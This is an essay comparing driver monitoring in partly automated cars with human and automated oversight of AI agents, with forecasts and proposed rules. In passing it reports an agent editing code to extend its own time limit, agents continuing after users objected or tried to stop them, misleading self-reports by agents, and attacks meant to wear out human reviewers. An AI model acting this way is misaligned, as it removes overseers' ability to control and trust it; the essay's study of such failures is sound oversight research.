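Scholars who defend oversight mandates tend to accept that people make poor supervisors and propose better arrangements. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues for designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, for instance by requiring them to justify their decisions and having several people decide together. Laux and Ruschemeier later proposed that the standards under the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Langer and colleagues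 suggest starting with a checklist and adding experiments where the checklist's results are unclear.

Green also accepts human oversight that is supported by evidence, so these replies are closer to Green's position than they first appear. The remaining disagreement is largely about who must produce the evidence, and when. Green would require it before an agency adopts the algorithm, much as aircraft manufacturers had to show that one pilot was as safe as two. Under the AI Act, most providers assess their own compliance, which is closer to American self-certification of cars than to European type approval.

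A mandate can be useful even when supervisors are often inattentive. Article 26 requires the deployer to give somebody the authority to intervene. Without that authority, an employee who notices a problem may be unable to stop the system. This is a good reason to keep the mandate, but it doesn't justify relying on it to catch most errors.

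## What does the driving record predict for AI agents?

Carmakers have been changing how they monitor drivers for more than ten years, while most of the documented changes to how AI agents' actions are approved date from 2026. If people supervise partly automated cars and AI agents in similar ways, and companies sell them in similar ways, the driving record should help predict how oversight of agents will change. The comparison is rough, so a prediction based on it is useful only if it is clear in advance what would prove it wrong.

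### Earlier comparisons with cars and aircraft

Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet point out in *Relational Archetypes* (2026) that most researchers who compare agents with cars have borrowed the levels of driving automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without such levels, regulators might hold very different agents to the same standard, creating needless barriers in some cases and dangerous gaps in others. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines each level by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom.

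Like SAE's levels, these schemes are limited because they describe what the human is supposed to do rather than what the human does. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if a person approves everything as a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the company's policy states.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita studied Tesla, airliners and missile defence in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), written for a research centre at Georgetown University. They describe an email that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after trying Autopilot in the weeks before the Williston crash. He had become "so comfortable" that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails or calls. They recommend qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. McNeill's email weakens the case for that recommendation, because he presumably understood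 Autopilot well and added that he knew this was not a recommended use.

Two US military cases suggest that more human control isn't always safer. The Army's approach to its Patriot missile system favoured the automation, and operators followed the automation when it was wrong. The Navy's approach to its Aegis system favoured the operator, and in that case bias against the automation caused harm.

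Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. The paper adds a danger in how developers train agents. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may favour plans that are easy to approve without thought. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened.

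Other writers draw lessons about regulators. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA blames the lack of American rules partly on industry pressure and partly on agencies having too few technically competent staff. The point about staffing doesn't depend on the article's badly dated view that language models merely guess the next word.

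The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-argued case against expecting a race to the bottom. It accepts that such races have been common, from steamboats to meatpacking, but argues that they end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. It finds that safer self-driving car companies have done better commercially. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

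Those three companies were developing driverless cars, and the authorities could stop them from operating. Tesla sells cars that need a supervisor, and the essay concedes that it is not yet clear how much Tesla's attitude to safety will hurt the company. So the argument seems sound where somebody can revoke a licence, but nobody licenses coding agents. Gupta (2020) summarizes a study of aviation that found preliminary signs of a gentle race to the top in safety. The same caution applies there, because airlines and aircraft makers work under some of the strictest regulators in any industry.

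### Five predictions to the end of 2028

The probabilities here are judgements, not calculations.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors still tell users to supervise agents, but ask them to approve a smaller share of actions | 85% | A leading vendor drops the duty for ordinary tasks and accepts responsibility for errors, or restores approval of every action as the default |
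| At least one large vendor besides Anthropic makes automated review the default in a general office agent, before any law restricts such updates | 85% | No such change by the end of 2028, or a law that first requires notice or approval |
| After a widely publicised harm, the vendor tightens its own check within a year, but no US federal rule sets a measurable standard for supervising agents | 70% | The vendor changes nothing for a year, or a federal agency sets a numerical limit |
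| Outside tests change vendors' settings before official technical standards do | 60% | Vendors make their main changes in order to meet a standard |
| Automated review survives, but no leading vendor routinely tests whether ordinary users are paying attention | 80% | A vendor drops automated review without replacing it, or plants test errors in ordinary users' work by default |

Tesla's manuals still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel after the car had largely stopped checking. Agent vendors have begun to do something similar. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI told users "you're always in control" when it announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, although its default mode no longer prompts them to. A vendor can easily add a written instruction,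 which may help it in court and doesn't interrupt the customer as a prompt does.

Google is a counterexample. Around 2014, its self-driving project lent employees cars for their commutes and recorded what they did while the car drove. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026) quotes the journalist John Markoff as saying that, after seeing the recordings, the company gave up on occasional human supervision and turned to a slow car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google removed the supervisor's role instead of keeping a duty that people were not fulfilling. But it had no supervised car on sale and could wait years for a better one. Agent vendors already earn money from supervised products, so they are less likely to do the same.

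The prediction about updates relies on American experience. In Europe, the law had to change before carmakers could let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and China now restricts updates to cars. None of these places has an equivalent of type approval for agents, so the American pattern is the most relevant. Anthropic extended automated review to most of its apps in October 2026, so the prediction is only that another large vendor will follow.

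The driving record gives limited support to the idea that outside pressure works faster than standards. Euro NCAP probably influenced carmakers, but there is little sign that the first American ratings did, and a verdict of about $243 million did not visibly make Tesla more cautious. The better evidence comes from AI agents. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing Anthropic's automated reviewer with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. No standard required the change, but Anthropic had invited the test, and a poor score from a tester it had not chosen might have had less effect. About 25 percent seems a high enough probability that court verdicts alone will work faster than standards, because a case that starts in 2026 may not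 finish by 2028.

General Motors kept its driver-facing camera because the camera made hands-free driving possible. Vendors of AI agents have the same kind of commercial reason to keep and improve an automated reviewer, because it lets an agent work for hours without stopping. Unlike GM's camera, however, the reviewer monitors the agent instead of the user, so a vendor can sell uninterrupted operation without ever finding out whether the user is paying attention.

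Monitoring that companies keep for commercial reasons may also fall short on safety. In March 2026, NTSB chair Homendy said that hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because people rely on them too much (Fortune, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*, 2026).

### How long does tightening take?

The interval between a crash and a stricter check depends heavily on who is acting.

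| Crash | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi crash, 29 March 2025 | Chinese ministry restricts advertising and updates, 16 April 2025 | 18 days |
| Williston, 7 May 2016 | Tesla adds a lockout, September 2016 | 4 months |
| Tempe, 18 March 2018 | Uber resumes testing with two operators, December 2018 | 9 months |
| Xiaomi crash, 29 March 2025 | China approves its mandatory standard, 27 June 2026 | 15 months |
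| Key Largo, 2019 | Verdict against Tesla, August 2025 | More than 6 years |
| Williston, 7 May 2016 | Autopilot recall, 12 December 2023 | 7 years and 7 months |
| Williston, 7 May 2016 | NTSB still asking for a federal requirement, 31 March 2026 | Nearly 9 years and 11 months, with no end yet |

NHTSA opened its first investigation within two months of the Williston crash and closed it without finding a defect. In August 2021, five years and three months after Williston, it opened the investigation that led to the recall, because of crashes into emergency vehicles. That investigation took two years and four months. The full seven years and seven months from Williston to the recall measures how long a weak check lasted after the first widely publicised death, but two years and four months is a better estimate of how long NHTSA takes once it has begun a serious inquiry.

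Because the remedy was a software download, Tesla could release it almost as soon as it filed the recall. Nearly all the delay came before anyone had decided that the cars needed a remedy, so releasing software faster would not have shortened it much.

Agents change quickly by comparison. In Claude Code, automated review went from a new option to the default for individual and Team plans in 143 days. NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation lasted about six times as long, and the time from the Williston crash to the recall was about 19 times as long. A regulator working at either pace would probably be examining settings the vendor had already replaced.

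If the longer delay applied to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the equivalent of the Autopilot recall would come in February 2034. That date is only an illustration, because the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing and not because an ordinary user failed to supervise. California also sued within about four months, and the EU has already written its oversight duties, though they don't yet apply. Seven years therefore seems too pessimistic as a general forecast, but it isn't for an American federal standard, because the wait for one in cars has already lasted longer.

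Another weakness of the prediction in the table is that if poor supervision of an agent causes no widely publicised harm by the end of 2028, nobody will learn how fast vendors respond to one.

### How supervising an agent differs from driving

| Difference from driving | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|
| The supervisor is rarely in physical danger | Less careful supervision |
| Harm may be hard to see or trace | Slower tightening |
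| One person may supervise many agents | Faster loosening |
| Software can do part of the checking | Faster loosening of human checks, with less loss of safety |
| Business customers may demand logs and notice | Slower loosening for those customers |
| Capability changes faster | Faster loosening, and rules that arrive later |
| A command to stop may not work | Less protection even from attentive people |
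| Attackers can exploit a tired supervisor | More harm from the same inattention |

Physical danger may do less to keep people attentive than it first seems. Joshua Brown's life depended on watching the road, yet his car detected his hands on the wheel for only about 1 percent of the time Autopilot was on. If fear of death doesn't keep people attentive, removing that fear can't make them much less attentive. The absence of physical danger could still weaken demand for better checks, because buyers have less to gain from them.

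How hard the harm is to see probably matters more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay contrasts transport, where people can usually trace an accident to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do. Agents can cause obvious harm, such as a deleted database, and harm that is hard to see, such as a slightly wrong analysis that a company relies on for a year. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an incident in which an outside academic found errors in a firm's work only after the firm had published it.

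Passi and Singh give the example of an agent that Sakana AI built to carry out scientific research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Somebody who saw only the finished result could easily have missed that. So vendors may tighten their checks after a spectacular failure as quickly as Tesla did after Williston, but the delay could be much longer than it was for cars when a failure is hard to notice.

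A driver supervises one car, but a person may have to keep up with ten agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. Vendors will therefore find it hard to keep prompting users frequently, even if they want to.

The best reason to expect AI agents to do better than the driving record suggests is that software can check other software. When a Tesla driver stopped watching, often nothing else could avoid the obstacle, but an automated reviewer may still block a dangerous command after a programmer stops reading prompts. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer did so far more often than people did. Users could therefore become safer even if human supervision weakened considerably. We can't predict from the driving record how often that will happen, because driver monitoring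 checked only the driver, who still had to check the car.

Business customers have already slowed one change. When Anthropic made automated review the default in August, it initially left the mode optional for Enterprise and cloud customers to give their administrators time to review the change. Administrators can also lock the setting for everyone in their organization. Carmakers have no comparable customer to satisfy when they update a family's car. Pressure from businesses protects consumers only if vendors offer everyone the features that businesses insist on.

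Users who notice that an AI agent is doing something wrong can't always stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* examines 42 incidents in which intervention failed. In 25, the agent carried on or did something worse after the user objected, and in 17 it continued after the user tried to interrupt it. Drivers, by contrast, can normally rely on the car to slow down when they brake. The tests required for agents should therefore cover the stop command as well as the person who uses it.

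The problem is worse with AI agents because attackers try to get past the human reviewer, whereas nobody is trying to make a driver inattentive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research at Google DeepMind on attacks designed to wear reviewers out with approval requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine waits for the user to judge its results, whereas an agent acts. The driving record partly supports them, because drivers in the Tesla field trial adapted largely by learning how long they could ignore the car's reminders.

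### A short record with one dominant carmaker

The record covers the United States, the countries that follow UNECE's rules, and China, and the sequence of events was different in each. Europe required gaze monitoring before it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Somebody who had studied only Tesla in America would have predicted that Europe would relax its checks first and regulate later. A forecast for AI agents could fail in the same way if a large market adopted something like type approval.

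Too much of the evidence also comes from Tesla. The prediction that a written duty to supervise will remain after the checks on it end is based almost entirely on that company. The prediction that useful monitoring will continue is better supported, because it draws on GM, Ford and the European rules. Anthropic is similarly overrepresented in the evidence on AI agents, because it publishes more than its rivals about what users do.

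Known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A company that kept a strict check for ten years without a notable crash, or quietly loosened one without harm, would give people little to write about. Leaving out either kind of case could make loosening look more closely linked to disaster than it is.

Because of these weaknesses, none of the probabilities is above 85 percent. The weaknesses are also a reason to prefer requirements that would be worth having even if the predictions are wrong.

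### Which requirements would withstand pressure?

A requirement is easier to weaken if nobody can tell whether it works. The most direct remedy is to measure whether supervisors catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests inserting faulty proposals among the genuine ones, and blocking any that the reviewer approves from taking effect. It also suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

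Such a test can be small. Suppose a bank wants to distinguish a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors from one who catches 60 percent. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 16, the better reviewer would fail about 4 percent of the time and the worse one would pass about 5 percent of the time. If one prompt in 100 is a test, a reviewer must see 2,000 prompts to finish. At 60 prompts an hour, that would take about 33 hours. But if automated review leaves only three prompts an hour across ten agents, the test would take 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. The bank would have to plant errors more often, and reviewers might learn to recognize them.

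Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge two other drawbacks. The measurements are a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use for other purposes, and people may start working towards the score instead of the goal behind it. An employer could limit the surveillance problem by using missed errors to trigger a break or a change of task, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and by keeping the results out of performance reviews.

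Independent tests protect against a vendor that chooses flattering measurements. They cost money and need access to the product, and a result may be out of date after the next release. Who pays for them also matters. Anthropic commissioned both of the outside evaluations it published in August 2026, whereas insurers, who want fewer claims, fund IIHS's car ratings. Insurers that cover losses caused by agents could fund similar tests, though they would first need enough claims data to know which failures are expensive.

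Mandatory records would make most of the other requirements easier to enforce. For cars, the NTSB wants recorders to save whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave the driver, and whether any part was faulty. A similar record for an agent would include the approval mode, what the user saw before approving, how long they took, and what the automated reviewer decided. It should record the agent's actions directly, because agents' accounts of their own work can be misleading. Passi and Singh would also give organizations that use agents a right to obtain the records relevant to an incident, with independent review. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since a full record of an office agent's work could contain medical details, passwords and private messages. Short retention periods and restricted access would help, but some evidence would be lost.

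Regulators could require notice or approval before a vendor loosens a check. China's limits on car updates show that this is possible, but approval can also delay a fix for a dangerous fault. Loosening is also hard to define. Anthropic's August change, for example, removed prompts for careful users but was stricter than the settings many others had chosen. Requiring vendors to give notice and publish test results for the old and new settings would avoid some of these disputes. Vendors could still make urgent security fixes immediately and explain them afterwards. Notice alone wouldn't stop a bad change, but it would give large customers time to refuse it.

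Liability for foreseeable misuse addresses the vendor's temptation to keep users responsible for oversight but stop checking that they do it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for people who take the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use AI agents. Instead of blaming the user, a court could ask whether the vendor should have expected people to stop reading the prompts, and what it did about that.

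interface, a European think tank, looks to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for what the car does while it is driving itself. Applying this to agents would require a clear line between tasks the agent performs on its own and those a person supervises. Without such a line, more liability could have a perverse effect. A vendor worried about lawsuits might add prompts simply to have proof that the user clicked "allow", and people would read them even less carefully. Courts are also slow, as the Key Largo case shows.

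If a legislature could adopt only one of these measures, requiring records would be a sensible choice. The legislature wouldn't have to decide in advance how much supervision is enough, and regulators and courts need records to judge anything else. Vendors could still weaken the rule by lobbying for narrow definitions, but those definitions would be visible in the text of the law, whereas a vendor can change a threshold without telling anyone.

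### When should supervision shrink?

None of this implies that people should approve agents' actions indefinitely. Each prompt about a harmless command uses up some of a person's limited attention. The Singapore Consensus describes forms of oversight that prompt people less often but more usefully, such as having them review a plan before the agent starts and flagging actions that can't be undone. It cites an Amazon service that distinguishes simply confirming an action from taking back control, which lets a person change the action's details.

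Agent vendors can also gather evidence of reliability much faster than carmakers can. If an agent completes about 30,000 independent tasks of one kind without serious harm, the vendor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious harm is below one in 10,000. A popular agent might complete that many tasks in a day. But the calculation assumes that somebody would notice every serious harm. If people notice only half, the vendor can be equally confident only that the rate is below one in 5,000. The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones and that nobody is attacking the agent. The vendor should repeat the count after each major update.

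A vendor that meets such a standard for a class of tasks could reasonably stop asking for approval. It should then also stop telling users that they are responsible for supervising those tasks. The aviation study that Gupta summarizes favours using AI first in areas such as maintenance and route planning, and only later in flight control. A similarly cautious order for agents would start with actions that are easy to reverse.

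Mitchell and colleagues doubt that human oversight will become obsolete, since no one has shown that future agents will be reliable enough to do without it. Passi and Singh go further and say it will always be necessary, because failure is a normal part of how agents work. They also observe that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users more easily become complacent and find it harder to notice when something goes wrong. This weakens the case for keeping a person as the main safeguard. Oversight may always be necessary, but requiring it gives little protection if people can't supervise a nearly reliable agent well.

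The hardest agents to oversee fail too often to work alone but too rarely to keep their supervisors alert. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes the same problem in cars and concludes that urging drivers to pay attention will not be enough. Ford partly addressed this problem by limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways. An employer could similarly limit an agent to working on a copy of a database and require a second person to approve any change to the original.
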